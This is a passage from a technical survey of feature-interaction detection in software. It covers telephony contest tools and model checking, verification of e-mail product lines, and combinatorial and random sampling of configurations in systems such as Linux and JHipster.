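Lutess won the award for the best tool. Du Bousquet's team tested 78 configurations, which matches the 66 pairs of different features plus each of the 12 features alone or paired with itself. For each one, the team wrote five to ten properties and ran 10 to 20 sequences of 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Du Bousquet reports around a million test cases per configuration. Twenty sequences of 10,000 steps make only 200,000, so her figure presumably includes the different arrangements of subscribers.

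The computers had 128 megabytes of memory. Lutess needed between 6 and 2,000 seconds to build a generator, depending on how many constraints the testers had placed on the users. A run of 1,000 steps took another 120 seconds. At that rate, a million steps would take about 33 hours.

Lutess reported 83 interactions. Du Bousquet compares her team's results with the contest committee's own list of interactions it believed to exist. She writes that three quarters of the 83 were valid, that 14 were invalid and that the team missed 19. These figures don't quite agree, because three quarters of 83 is about 62, which would leave 21 invalid reports, while 14 invalid reports would leave 69 valid ones, or 83 per cent. If the committee's list consisted of the valid reports and the missed interactions, Lutess, the best tool in the contest, missed a little over a fifth of the list on either count.

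The invalid reports came mainly from properties that the committee did not accept. For example, the Teen Line feature restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team concluded that the switch should not charge any calls to the line during those hours unless someone entered the code. But if the subscriber also has call forwarding, an incoming call during those hours is forwarded to another number, and the subscriber pays for the forwarded part. Lutess reported this as a violation, but the committee counted the report as invalid because the feature description covered only restrictions on calls, not charges.

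The team missed some interactions because none of its properties mentioned the end of a call, which the informal descriptions took for granted. For most features, replacing the receiver ends the call. With call waiting, the communication can continue afterward, so the same action has two meanings when call waiting is combined with another feature. Without a property covering the end of a call, Lutess could have run for months without reporting these interactions.

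The tool was also useful before the search began. By testing single features, the team found that some diagrams lacked a transition and that an expected message never arrived in certain situations. The team also tested the oracles by running them in place of the switch and having a person judge the output. Du Bousquet considers writing the oracle the hardest part of the process.

### Model checking and state explosion

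Unlike random testing, *model checking* can prove that an interaction is absent, if it finishes. It automatically explores every reachable state of a model. The model checker starts in the initial state, with every telephone idle. It works out what happens after each possible input, checks the property each time and adds any new states to a list. It then does the same from every state on the list. If the property fails, the checker prints the inputs that led to the failure. If the list runs out first, no run of the model can violate the property.

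Searching is difficult because the number of joint states grows quickly as features are added. Four plain telephones with six states each have at most 6⁴ = 1,296 joint states. The contest's diagram for call forwarding has 16 states. If each telephone also had a forwarding feature of that size, it would have up to 6 × 16 = 96 states, and four telephones would have up to 96⁴, or about 85 million, joint states. Many of those combinations can never occur, but the checker has to find out which ones can. This growth is called *state explosion*.

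Du Bousquet tried model checking on the same models and properties with Lesar, a checker for Lustre programs. Lesar can't handle numerical variables, so she recoded the numbers as true-or-false values. She also split long properties into parts to make the checks shorter. She began with small features, worked up to larger ones, and stopped after 12 pairs. Even the simplest pairs required more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions.

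Lutess had found 12 interactions in those 12 pairs, and Lesar found six of them. The other six were in four pairs for which Lesar ran out of memory or time before building its model. Three of those pairs included call forwarding, and the fourth included forwarding on busy. Using three telephones instead of four didn't help. Lutess had also found every counterexample that Lesar produced.

Her account of the pair in the worked case, forwarding and number delivery, is inconsistent. She lists the pair among the four failures, but also writes that Lesar built the model and found an interaction after fewer than 100 states, then ran out of memory before checking the remaining properties. If the second statement is right, the checker was still useful for finding a fault quickly, even when it could not prove that there were no others.

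For the two simplest pairs, Lesar proved the properties for every possible arrangement of subscribers, which Lutess could not do, so nobody had to guess which arrangements mattered. When a model was too big for that, du Bousquet had to check several fixed arrangements separately. A proof still depends on the model's assumptions. Lesar once proved a false property because the description of the users was too restrictive and excluded the actions that would have violated it. Lesar also used the team's own properties, so it would have missed the call waiting cases just as Lutess did.

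Du Bousquet concludes that testing suits the problem better than model checking. Her comparison supports this only for 12 pairs on a small workstation in the late 1990s, and she had helped build one of the two tools. Other researchers met the same obstacle. In the review by Calder and colleagues, only one of the ten methods that combine properties with a model carried out full model checking. Two had no automated analysis, and the others relied on techniques such as simulation, random tests or restricted model checking. Some researchers used symmetry to reduce the number of states. If four telephones have the same features, for example, checking a state in which Alice is talking to Bob also covers the matching state in which Carol is talking to Dave.

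### The second contest

The organisers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest again wanted a simple comparison of automated tools, and hoped to produce a catalogue of interactions. They also encouraged entrants to look for three-way interactions, which the first contest had left out. They planned to judge each tool by how many of the features its language could express and how many valid interactions it found. The first criterion matters because a tool can't find interactions involving a feature that its language can't express.

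The second Feature Interaction Contest also had two phases. According to its published dates, entrants had five months from August 1999 for the first set of features and two weeks for the additions, which were group ringing and call transfer, where a subscriber passes a call to a third person. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000), in *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)*, compared the submissions for the workshop in Glasgow that May. Calder and colleagues, three of whom helped to run the second contest, write that the tools in the two contests found interactions that nobody had expected. This is important because they also complain that most published trials used interactions researchers already knew about.

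### Filtering before the search

Twelve features is a small number for a telephone company. A switch with 300 features has 44,850 pairs. At 33 hours per pair, testing them all on a workstation like the one in Grenoble would take about 170 years. Someone would first have to write properties for every feature.

Many researchers therefore run a quick *filter* before the slower, detailed search. The filter uses a rough description of each feature to discard pairs that are unlikely to interact. A crude filter might keep a pair only if both features respond to the same event or change the same connection. A European research project called P509 proposed a complete procedure in which engineers filter the combinations, look for interactions in those that remain, and then decide how to resolve them.

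Calder and colleagues tabulate 18 software engineering methods, seven of which include filtering. Two of the seven had undergone industrial-scale trials. One uses tables of interactions, and the other uses *use case maps*, diagrams that trace the path of a scenario through a system. The reviewers consider filtering the most coherent part of this research. They take its popularity as a sign that many researchers had come to see automated tools as a guide to the thorough manual analysis that was still needed.

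How much work a filter saves depends on the features. Among the 28 pairs that Griffeth checked, even a perfect filter could have discarded only the eight without a documented interaction. A filter would save more work on a large system in which many features have little to do with each other. A filter can also discard a pair that does interact, and the detailed search will not catch the mistake because it examines only the pairs that remain.

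### PathStar

Most of these methods were tried only on small examples. Calder and colleagues name one exception, Holzmann and Smith's work on PathStar. PathStar was a telephone switching product from Lucent, the parent company of Bell Laboratories, and the two researchers worked with its developers for eighteen months, from the first design of the code in 1998 until after sales began in 2000. Holzmann and Smith checked the C program that handled the calls, whereas the contest entrants had worked from diagrams.

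In *Software Analysis and Model Checking* (2002), Holzmann explains why the team did not build the model by hand. A person writing a model can introduce a fault that the real program doesn't have. This is mostly harmless, because the checker prints the faulty run and somebody can see the mistake. But the person can also leave out a fault that the program does have, in which case the checker reports success and nobody has a reason to look further.

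Their tool, FeaVer, extracts the model from the program. It first converts each selected function into a graph of its statements and branches. A lookup table specifies which statements to keep, simplify or drop. If a branch depends on data that the table drops, FeaVer can replace the condition with a free choice, so that the model checker Spin tries both branches. Spin then searches for a run that violates a property. When the developers changed the code, FeaVer could usually extract a new model with the same table and repeat the check with almost no help.

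*Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes how developers used the system through a web browser. A database held each feature's requirements and the latest result for each requirement. When a check failed, the developer could see the violation as a chart of the messages involved or as a detailed path through the source code.

Holzmann reports that model checking found about ten times as many defects as traditional testing did. He was measuring his own method, and he counted design and coding errors of every kind without saying how many were feature interactions. He also expects almost any method that differs enough from ordinary testing to find additional faults, because testing misses so many. He says customers typically go on to report between 0.5 and 5 defects per thousand lines of industrial code, and he suspects the true number is at least ten times higher. The tenfold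 result is still the best evidence from this period that such a search can be worthwhile for a commercial telephone product.

FeaVer also checked for properties that passed for the wrong reason. Suppose a property states what must happen after a customer flashes the hook switch. If no run of the model contains a flash, the property can't fail, and Spin reports a pass. FeaVer therefore drew each property as a small automaton and coloured the states that no run had reached. If most of them were coloured, the pass probably meant nothing. The counters in Lutess had a similar purpose.

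The program that Holzmann and Smith checked was small. *Software Model Checking in Practice* puts the code in several early successes of this kind, including the one with FeaVer, at a few thousand lines at most. It then describes model checking on a much larger Lucent program, the call-processing library for base stations in CDMA mobile telephone networks. For PathStar, repeated checks needed little effort, but the first one took work because somebody had to choose the functions, connect them to each other in the model and fill in the lookup table. Holzmann writes that this took thought and experiment.

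## Checking a whole product line at once

Holzmann and Smith checked the code of a single telephone switch. A product line contains a separate program for each configuration, and a fault may occur in only a few of them. Apel, von Rhein and colleagues (2013) point out in *Feature-interaction detection based on feature-based specifications* that 33 independent optional features are enough to generate a different program for every person on Earth, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. In *A Case Study in Using ACL2 for Feature-Oriented Verification*, Fisler and Roberts (2004) consider it infeasible to verify each program from scratch. It would also be wasteful, because the programs share most of their code.

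### How a tool merges feature modules

To check the whole family at once, a tool must take into account how the features fit together. The product lines discussed here combine features by *superimposition*. *A Case Study on Feature-Aware Verification* (Boxleitner, 2011) describes how the tool FeatureHouse does this. FeatureHouse turns each feature module into a tree whose nodes are the named parts of the program, such as classes, fields and functions. It then merges two trees from the root down, combining nodes that have the same name and type and copying all the others into the result.

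Functions need a special rule, because a tool can't sensibly mix the statements of two functions. When two modules define the same function, the added module's version replaces the earlier one but can call it through the keyword `original`. In the base e-mail client, for example, the function `incoming` delivers a message to its recipient. The Decrypt module has its own `incoming`, which decrypts the message and then calls `original`. FeatureHouse keeps the base version under a new name and redirects the call to it. The merged program decrypts each message before delivering it, and neither developer has to edit the other's file.

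The order of merging matters because each new version of a function wraps the earlier ones, so the module merged last acts first. Forward also replaces `incoming`, with a version that sends the message on and then calls `original`. If the developer merges Forward and then Decrypt, the client decrypts a message before forwarding it. The opposite order also compiles, but the client then forwards the message while it is still encrypted for the first recipient, so the next recipient can't read it.

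A compiler catches some bad combinations, such as a module that calls a function missing from the program. *Detecting Dependences and Interactions in Feature-Oriented Design*, by Apel, Scholz and colleagues, calls this a structural dependence and contrasts it with a semantic dependence, where the program compiles but behaves wrongly when the other feature is absent. In the paper's model of a graph library, one feature limits every node to two outgoing edges, on the assumption that the graph is a tree. A different optional feature makes it a tree. If a customer selects only the first, the model contains no type error, but its graphs may not be binary trees.

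### Hall's study of e-mail

The standard test case for this work comes from Hall, of AT&T Labs, who specified ten common e-mail features and found 27 interactions among them. Fisler and Roberts list the features as basic delivery, signing, signature verification, encryption, decryption, forwarding, anonymous remailing, automatic reply, filtering by the sender's host, and mail hosting. Ten features form 55 pairs, counting each feature paired with itself, so Hall found about one interaction for every two pairs. He searched partly by intuition and partly by simulation, and concluded that developers would have to revise nine of the ten features after combining them.

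Two of these features, remailing and automatic reply, conflict in an example from Zave. Bob corresponds with Alice but doesn't want her to know who he is. She knows him only as anon@remailer, an address on a server that forwards her messages to his real address, Bob@host2. Bob goes on vacation and turns on his automatic reply.

Alice writes from Alice@host1 to anon@remailer. The remailer changes the destination to Bob@host2 and forwards the message. When it arrives, the automatic reply feature swaps the sender and destination addresses and sends its notice from Bob@host2 directly to Alice@host1. Alice learns Bob's identity from the sender's address.

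The remailer handled Alice's message correctly, but the reply never passed through it. Automatic reply relies on people who write to Bob already knowing the address where their messages arrive, and a remailer hides that address. Call screening failed for a similar reason when forwarding sent a call to a telephone other than the one dialled. To protect Bob, the reply feature would need the address Alice originally wrote to, but the remailer has replaced it. Fisler and Roberts describe an automatic reply that answers only the first message from each sender, which spares Alice repeated notices but still identifies Bob.

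Calder and Miller (2003), in *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, automated the search for interactions among five of Hall's features (encryption, decryption, filtering, forwarding and automatic reply). They wrote a property for each feature, and a script built a model for every pair and every relevant assignment of features to users. The model checker Spin then searched them all overnight and reported eight cases of interaction in five pairs. Hall had listed all five pairs, but only with the two features at different places in the network. In three of the eight cases, both features were at the same place, such as when one user had both automatic reply and a filter.

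Each of these models had only a few e-mail users. Calder and Miller therefore built further models in which one extra process stood for any number of additional users and could send any message those users could. The search found no new interactions, so the earlier results hold for these five features however many people use the system.

One of the eight cases is hard to regard as a fault. Calder and Miller's encryption property requires a subscriber's messages to be encrypted when the recipient receives them, while their decryption property requires everything a subscriber receives to be decrypted. A message from someone with the first feature to someone with the second can't satisfy both, so the tool reports a conflict even when one user encrypts a message and the other decrypts it, as intended. A property about messages on the network would have avoided this false alarm.

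### A property for encryption alone

The most direct way to rule out a bad interaction is to write a requirement that names both features. Apel and colleagues illustrate this with a building that has fire control and flood control. When a fire starts, fire control turns on the sprinklers. Flood control then detects water on the floor and shuts off the supply, and the building burns down. A requirement that fire control take precedence would expose the problem, but only someone who knows about both features can write it. The developer of a browser extension, for example, can't know about every other extension a user might install.

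In their 2011 report, Apel and colleagues wanted to find such conflicts with properties written for one feature at a time. Their main example is the earlier e-mail client, in which encryption and forwarding conflict. Encrypting a message requires the recipient's public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only the recipient can unlock.

Suppose host 1 sends host 2 an encrypted message. Host 2 decrypts it, and Forward passes the message, now addressed to host 3, to the function `outgoing`. Encrypt's version of `outgoing` finds no key for host 3 and sends the message as plain text.

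A developer who knew about Forward might write that its function must never send a message unencrypted if the message arrived encrypted. The developer of Encrypt may not know that this function exists. However, Encrypt is built on the base client, so the property can refer to the base client's functions for incoming and outgoing mail instead. In simplified form, it reads:

```
before incoming(message):
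    message.arrived_encrypted = is_encrypted(message)

after outgoing(message):
    if message.arrived_encrypted and not is_encrypted(message):
        fail
```

The first part runs before Decrypt processes the message and records whether it arrived encrypted. The second part runs whenever the client sends a message. Only the property can access the field `arrived_encrypted`, and properties are not allowed to have side effects, so the check can't change what the client does.

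A tool inserts both parts into the merged program, and a model checker looks for a run that reaches `fail`. The test scenario does not specify whether host 1 encrypted the message or whether host 2 has host 3's key, so the checker tries both possibilities for each. It reaches `fail` when host 1 encrypted the message and host 2 lacks the key. The checker prints the path to the failure, which passes through Forward's code, so the developer can see that forwarding caused the problem even though the property does not refer to it.

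The same property would catch any later feature that sends a decrypted message on through `outgoing`. It could miss a feature that copies the decrypted text into a new message, because the record of how the text arrived is attached to the original message. Apel, Speidel and colleagues also warn that a violation may be due to an ordinary defect in a single feature (*Detection of Feature Interactions using Feature-Aware Verification*, the shorter version of the 2011 work).

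### One program for the whole family

Once every feature has its properties, the simplest procedure is to generate each valid configuration and check it against the properties of the features it contains. Apel and colleagues call this the brute-force approach. Their alternative, *variability encoding*, produces one program that can behave like any member of the product line. They adapted it from a method by Post and Sinz, who replaced the compile-time options in C programs with ordinary `if` statements.

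The tool first adds a Boolean variable for each feature, which is true when the feature is on. It then merges all the modules in the usual order. Where a feature replaces a function, the tool keeps both versions under new names and gives the old name to a *dispatcher*, a short function that chooses between them. In a client with Forward as its only optional feature, the dispatcher for incoming mail works like this:

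```
incoming(message):
    if Forward:
        incoming_Forward(message)
    else:
        incoming_EMailClient(message)
```

If several features replace the same function, their dispatchers form a chain. For example, Decrypt's version of `incoming` calls `original`, which may lead to a second dispatcher that checks whether Forward is on.

Some combinations of features are invalid, so the tool also writes the rules for valid configurations as a Boolean formula. For the client with encryption, decryption and forwarding, the formula is

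EMailClient ∧ (Encrypt ⇔ Decrypt)

Of the 16 possible settings of the four variables, this formula allows only the four sensible configurations described earlier. The tool places the whole program inside a test of the formula, so a run with an invalid setting ends immediately.

Finally, the tool leaves the feature variables without fixed values, so the model checker has to consider every value they could have, just as it considers both possibilities for the missing key. One search therefore covers all valid configurations. This saves work because the checker can examine only once the code that many configurations share, whereas the brute-force approach starts again for each program.

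Apel and colleagues prove that, for every valid configuration, the combined program set to that configuration satisfies a feature's property if and only if the separately built program does. They prove this by adding the features one at a time. When a new feature is off, its dispatchers call the old functions, so the program behaves as it did before. When the feature is on, the dispatchers call the new functions, which reach the old ones only through `original`, as in a separately built program. The proof assumes that every valid configuration is free of type errors.

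### Forty e-mail clients

Apel and colleagues built a version of Hall's client in C, with ten modules and 40 valid configurations. They checked all 40 separately, then checked the combined program. Both methods found all nine interactions that the study covered from Hall's list, and one that Hall had not documented. In that new interaction, between Decrypt and Forward, a host forwards a message to another host that can't decrypt it.

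The nine interactions are only a third of Hall's 27 because the study left out the server side of his system. The client has no anonymous remailer, for instance, so the study doesn't show whether a property written for one feature would have protected Bob.

Searching the combined program once was about ten times faster than checking the configurations separately when the task was to prove that an interaction never occurs, but 10 to 100 times slower when the task was to find an interaction that does occur. Apel and colleagues had not expected this, because earlier work, such as a study by Classen and others of a mine pump controller with nine features, had reported large gains. That study had not considered how many of the configurations were faulty.

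The difference has two causes. The combined program contains the code of every feature and is harder to search than any single client. The brute-force approach can also stop at the first faulty configuration. The interaction between Encrypt and Decrypt occurs in all 40 configurations, so the first check finds it, while the one between Encrypt and Verify, the feature that checks signatures, occurs in only eight.

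If *b* of *n* configurations are faulty and the tester checks them in random order, finding the first faulty one takes an average of (*n* + 1)/(*b* + 1) checks. With eight faulty clients out of 40, this is 41/9, or about 4.6 checks. With one faulty client it is 20.5, and if none is faulty the tester has to check all 40. Variability encoding is therefore most useful when few configurations contain interactions. Apel and colleagues suggest checking some separate configurations early in development, when faults are common, and using the combined program later to prove that none remain.

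As with the telephone models, such a proof covers only the properties that somebody has written. The properties in this study were also limited to things that must never happen. The 2011 tool did not support requirements that something eventually happens, such as the arrival of an automatic reply in Calder and Miller's work. One of the two model checkers, CBMC, explores runs only up to a fixed length, but it could prove the absence of faults in this client because every loop had a known maximum number of repetitions.

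The method also needs the code of every feature in advance, which is impossible for browser extensions from many independent developers. An alternative is to do most of the checking on each feature alone. In earlier work by Fisler and others, a tool calculated the conditions under which a feature would keep its property and tested them when developers added other features. A failed condition indicated an interaction. Fisler and Roberts tried something similar on four of Hall's features with ACL2, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. A failure is harder to interpret with ACL2, because it may fail to prove a true statement until somebody supplies an intermediate step. Fisler and Roberts described their work as early-stage.

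### Ten product lines

In a 2013 study, Apel and colleagues examined how often properties written for one feature are enough to find an interaction. They define the *implementation base* of a feature as the feature itself and any others whose code it uses. A property is *feature-based* if it refers to nothing outside that base. The encryption property above is feature-based because Encrypt already uses the base client's functions, but it would not be if it referred to Forward's function.

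Apel and colleagues included all ten feature-oriented systems with written specifications that they could find. They counted the feature-based properties and the known interactions that those properties had detected.

| System | Features | Configurations | Feature-based properties | Interactions they detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail client | 9 | 40 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| Lift | 6 | 20 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
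| Mine pump | 7 | 64 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Peer-to-peer network protocol | 8 | 48 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| File system | 8 | 64 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| List structure | 5 | 16 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Bank account | 6 | 24 | 5 of 5 | none known |
| Graph library | 4 | 8 | 4 of 4 | none known |
| Exam database | 4 | 8 | 4 of 4 | none known |
| Payment card | 4 | 6 | 4 of 4 | none known |

In total, 49 of the 56 properties (88 per cent) were feature-based, and these detected 24 of the 32 known interactions (75 per cent). The paper's conclusion swaps the two percentages.

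In the lift example, checking a property of the base system can reveal a conflict with a feature written later. The property is that the lift must not change direction while somebody further along in its current direction is waiting for it. An optional feature gives priority to calls from the top floor. With this feature, if the lift is going down to answer a call when somebody on the top floor presses the button, it turns round and violates the property.

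In the e-mail client, one property that failed the test belongs to Verify. It requires the message to be readable whenever Verify runs, because the client needs plain text to check a signature. If the client lacks the right key, Verify can't check the signature, even if the signature is valid. The function that tests whether a message is readable belongs to Encrypt, which Verify doesn't otherwise use. A developer could make the property feature-based by moving that function into the base client, but Apel and colleagues call this a hack because the function has to do with encryption. All seven properties that were not feature-based involved exactly two features, which interacted in each case.

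The 2011 report had claimed success for all ten interactions in the e-mail client, using properties with only local knowledge. The 2013 count was eight, probably because the definition of a local property was stricter.

The overall figure of 75 per cent also combines very different results from different systems. Feature-based properties detected 20 of 22 interactions in the e-mail client, lift and mine pump, but only four of ten in the other three systems with known interactions. All ten systems were small, with at most nine features, so a few more file systems in the sample could have changed the result considerably.

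The list of known interactions also favoured the method. The original researchers had found all 32 with automated verification, so the list leaves out interactions that violated none of the written properties. Feature-based properties can therefore probably detect fewer than 75 per cent of all interactions.

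## Testing a sample of configurations

The ten product lines that Apel and colleagues compared had at most nine features each. Linux had 16,490 features in 14 million lines of code in December 2015, according to *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017). Type checkers can handle every configuration at once, but in 2017 Abal and colleagues knew of no other effective tool that could. Testers therefore commonly build some of the configurations, run each one like an ordinary program and hope that the faults involve only a few options.

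### Covering every pair

The BusyBox command `ls`, which lists files, has nine optional features and so up to 512 versions. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* describes a conflict between two of these features, one that sorts the files and one that also lists the contents of subdirectories. The second feature keeps its files in a chain, where each entry points to the next, and then releases the memory one entry at a time, starting from the entry in first position. This releases all the memory only if that entry is the head of the chain. Sorting changes which entry is in first position, so with both features on, the program can start partway along the chain and never release the earlier entries.

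This is a *t-way interaction* with t = 2, because it appears only when two particular options have particular values. A tester who doesn't know which two options to suspect can still be sure of including them. For three options, four tests are enough:

| Test | Sort files | List subdirectories | A third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
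| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns of this table contain all four combinations of on and off. Such a table is a *covering array*, which *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines as a matrix that includes all t-way combinations of values. This table has 2-way, or pairwise, coverage. Test 4 includes the memory leak. No test has all three options on, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

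The saving grows with the number of options. Twenty on/off options have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations, but eight tests can cover every combination of settings for any two options. In test 1, every option is off. Each option is on in exactly four of the other seven tests, and no two options are on in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, enough for 20 options. Any two options are on together at least once because 4 + 4 is more than 7. Each is also on at least once without the other because their sets of four differ. Test 1 covers the case where both are off.

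Higher values of t require more tests. Six on/off options have 64 combinations and each test can contain only one of them, so 6-way coverage takes at least 64 tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that real arrays may be two or three times the minimum size. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, but it rises steeply with the number of values each option can take. For 20 options with ten values each, they expect that 4-way coverage could take 20,000 tests.

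### The arithmetic of random samples

A tester can also choose configurations at random. If every option is on or off with equal probability, a quarter of all configurations contain a given two-option fault, and a sample of *n* misses it with probability (3/4)ⁿ. Seventeen configurations bring this below 1 per cent (sixteen just fail to). A six-option fault is in one configuration out of 64, and a 99 per cent chance of including it takes 293. More generally, for a fault in a fraction *p* of the configurations:

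n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This formula does not depend on the total number of options, so seventeen random configurations work as well for a program with 2,000 independent options as for one with 20.

That figure applies to one particular fault, however. Twenty options form 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 in total, and 17 random configurations miss about six of them on average. With 40 random configurations, the chance of missing any of the 760 falls below 1 per cent, while the covering array included them all in eight.

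Constraints between options can make the calculation useless. In JHipster, a program that generates web applications, one fault occurs when the user combines the MongoDB database with login through social networks. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, found this combination in 128 of 26,256 configurations, or 0.49 per cent, instead of the 25 per cent expected if the options were independent. The combination is rare because a user can choose only one type of database, and social login is available for only one type of application. At that rate, a random sample needs 943 configurations for a 99 per cent chance of including the fault. A covering array is certain to include it, because it must contain every pair of options that the constraints allow.

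Constraints also make it hard to draw a random sample. JHipster has 48 options and 162,508 valid configurations, so setting each option on or off at random would produce a valid configuration about once in 1.7 billion attempts. A constraint solver can produce valid configurations directly, but its internal order determines which come first, so the sample may be far from random. Abal and colleagues decided against uniform sampling of Linux for this reason. Checking whether a tool samples uniformly has become a research subject of its own, and *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) is devoted to it.

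The formula also holds only if a faulty configuration always fails its test. Bob's telephone, which has call waiting and call forwarding on busy, works correctly until somebody rings him during a conversation. If only one test in ten includes the event that triggers the fault, the chance of finding a two-option fault with each random configuration drops from 1/4 to 1/40, and the tester needs 182 configurations instead of 17. If the tests never include that event, testing more configurations will not help. In the 1998 contest, du Bousquet's team had counters to detect this during random testing.

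### How many options real faults need

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know how many conditions must hold at once for a program to fail. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device failure that required two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow rate below 2.2 litres per minute.

The 2004 paper analyses 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing scientific data, and compares them with earlier studies. In one of these, which covered 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the faults. Only three faults needed more than two conditions to trigger them, and the most complex needed four. In another study, of early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent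 of the failures. None of the failures that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed in any of the systems needed more than six conditions.

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations, but doesn't promise that this will find every defect. Testing only pairs is less reliable. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which pairwise testing could identify 50 to 97 per cent of faults. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise testing found over 80 per cent of the bugs in two categories but only about half of those in the engine and the interfaces.

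The evidence for the rule is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and a failure with many conditions is probably harder to notice, reproduce and describe than a simple one. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies with a maximum of four to six conditions, one of which used errors that researchers had planted. The Mozilla and Apache study, however, was biased toward higher counts because it treated doubtful conditions as necessary. The conditions are also often input values, such as the flow rate, rather than features that a customer selects.

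Kuhn and colleagues add that the approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Telephone switching software depends on such sequences. For example, whether two copies of Call ASAP keep blocking each other's calls depends on when each copy dials. A covering array of options would include both copies but might not reproduce the timing.

Abal and colleagues searched the change histories of Linux, Apache, BusyBox and the 3D printer control program Marlin for bug fixes that mentioned an option or changed optional code. They then examined the candidates by hand. Their public database contains 98 bugs that occur only in some configurations, 43 of them in Linux, and a small program to reproduce each bug.

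One of the Linux bugs is in the driver for the TWL4030 chip. The driver uses a pointer, a variable that should hold a memory address, but only the code for another option, OF_IRQ, puts an address in it. When the driver is on and OF_IRQ is off, the driver tries to read from an empty pointer. A covering array includes this combination, but a tester who switched on as many options as possible would miss the bug.

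According to Halin and colleagues, 22 of the 43 Linux bugs involve two options, and three is the next most common number. If that were typical, pairwise testing would find a substantial share of such bugs only by chance. But Abal and colleagues warn against drawing statistical conclusions from their collection. They gave low priority to complicated fixes, and bugs that involve many options may well need such fixes.

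A compiler would have reported 42 of the 98 bugs if somebody had compiled the right configuration, so compiling a sample of configurations can be useful even if nobody runs them. The bugs involve 155 different features, and 139 of these appear in only one bug. Testers therefore can't save effort by concentrating on a few features that have caused bugs before.

The number of options involved in a fault also depends on how one describes the fault. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* defines a selection of option values as a cause of a failure if every valid configuration with that selection fails, and if this would no longer be true after dropping any one of the values. Its example is an e-mail system with a choice of three ciphers, Caesar, AES and RSA, and the effect to be explained is that an attacker needs a long time to read a message. AES and RSA are each a cause on their own.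 Having encryption on and Caesar off is also a cause, and it covers the same configurations as AES and RSA together, but with two options instead of one.

### Every configuration of JHipster

Sampling methods are difficult to compare on a list of known bugs, because nobody knows which bugs the list is missing. Halin and colleagues solved this for JHipster 3.6.1 by testing every configuration in a reduced set. They cut the 162,508 configurations to 26,256, for instance by leaving out the Oracle database, which was hard to automate. Two people spent four months building the test system. Eighty machines then ran the tests over four nights, using 4,376 hours of processor time.

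For each configuration, the system generated a web application, compiled it, ran the tests that JHipster supplies and packaged the result. Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 (35.7 per cent) failed. The researchers searched the results for combinations of options that always led to failure and compared them with JHipster's bug reports. They attributed 242 of the failures to their own network and tools, and the rest to six faults.

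Five of the six faults involve two options. The one that broke the most configurations, 3,519, occurs when the MariaDB database is used with Gradle, a tool for building programs, and comes from a missing line in a template. The conflict between MongoDB and social login broke the fewest. The sixth fault involves four options: a particular type of application, MariaDB, the packaging system Docker, and no search engine.

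Halin and colleagues had a complete list of faults, so they could score each sampling method. The table gives averages over many samples for methods with a random element.

| Method | Configurations | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| JHipster's own selection | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 |
| As different from each other as possible | 12 | 2.8 |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 |
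| Every set of three | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 |
| All options on except one | 34 | 2.4 |
| All options off except one | 34 | 3.1 |
| As many on as possible, then as many off | 2 | 0.7 |

The sample that covered every pair of options was certain to include the five faults caused by two options, so the fault it missed must have been the one caused by four. The sample of 126 found that fault by luck, because a sample that covers every set of three options also includes many sets of four. Random samples of the same size did nearly as well, falling short mainly on the rare faults. For example, 41 random configurations have only an 18 per cent chance of including MongoDB with social login.

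Testing two configurations, one with as many options on as possible and one with as many off, takes little effort but is unreliable. An earlier study by Medeiros and colleagues found it a good compromise for 135 known faults in 24 C programs. In JHipster, many configurations fit the description, and the ones the constraint solver happened to return first contained no fault. Halin and colleagues recommend choosing at random among the configurations that fit.

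JHipster's developers had chosen their 12 configurations for popularity, and fewer than 20 per cent of installations used Gradle. They also had a tight budget and wanted results quickly after every change, but their free test service ran only five builds at a time. Covering every pair of options would have taken 41 builds. They pointed out that a random sample might miss a problem in a very popular option, which would force an emergency release, whereas a problem in a rare option would not. This is a fair objection to the table, which counts every fault equally however many users it affects. But testing the 12 popular configurations revealed none of the faults, including the one with MariaDB and Gradle, so the developers would probably have done better to replace some of those configurations with unusual ones. They later raised the number to 19 and added larger daily tests.

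The list of six faults is complete only for problems that these tests could detect. The tests executed 45 per cent of the Java code on average and 32 per cent of the JavaScript. Most of the faults stopped the application from building, so they were obvious. The e-mail client that forwards a decrypted message as plain text would have built and run without reporting an error, and Halin and colleagues would have recorded it as a success unless one of the supplied tests checked for encryption.

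Their results agree fairly well with other studies of real programs. In one study they review, by Apel and colleagues, the sample covering every set of three options was the best compromise between time and faults found, of the samples compared.

### Smaller samples and better guesses

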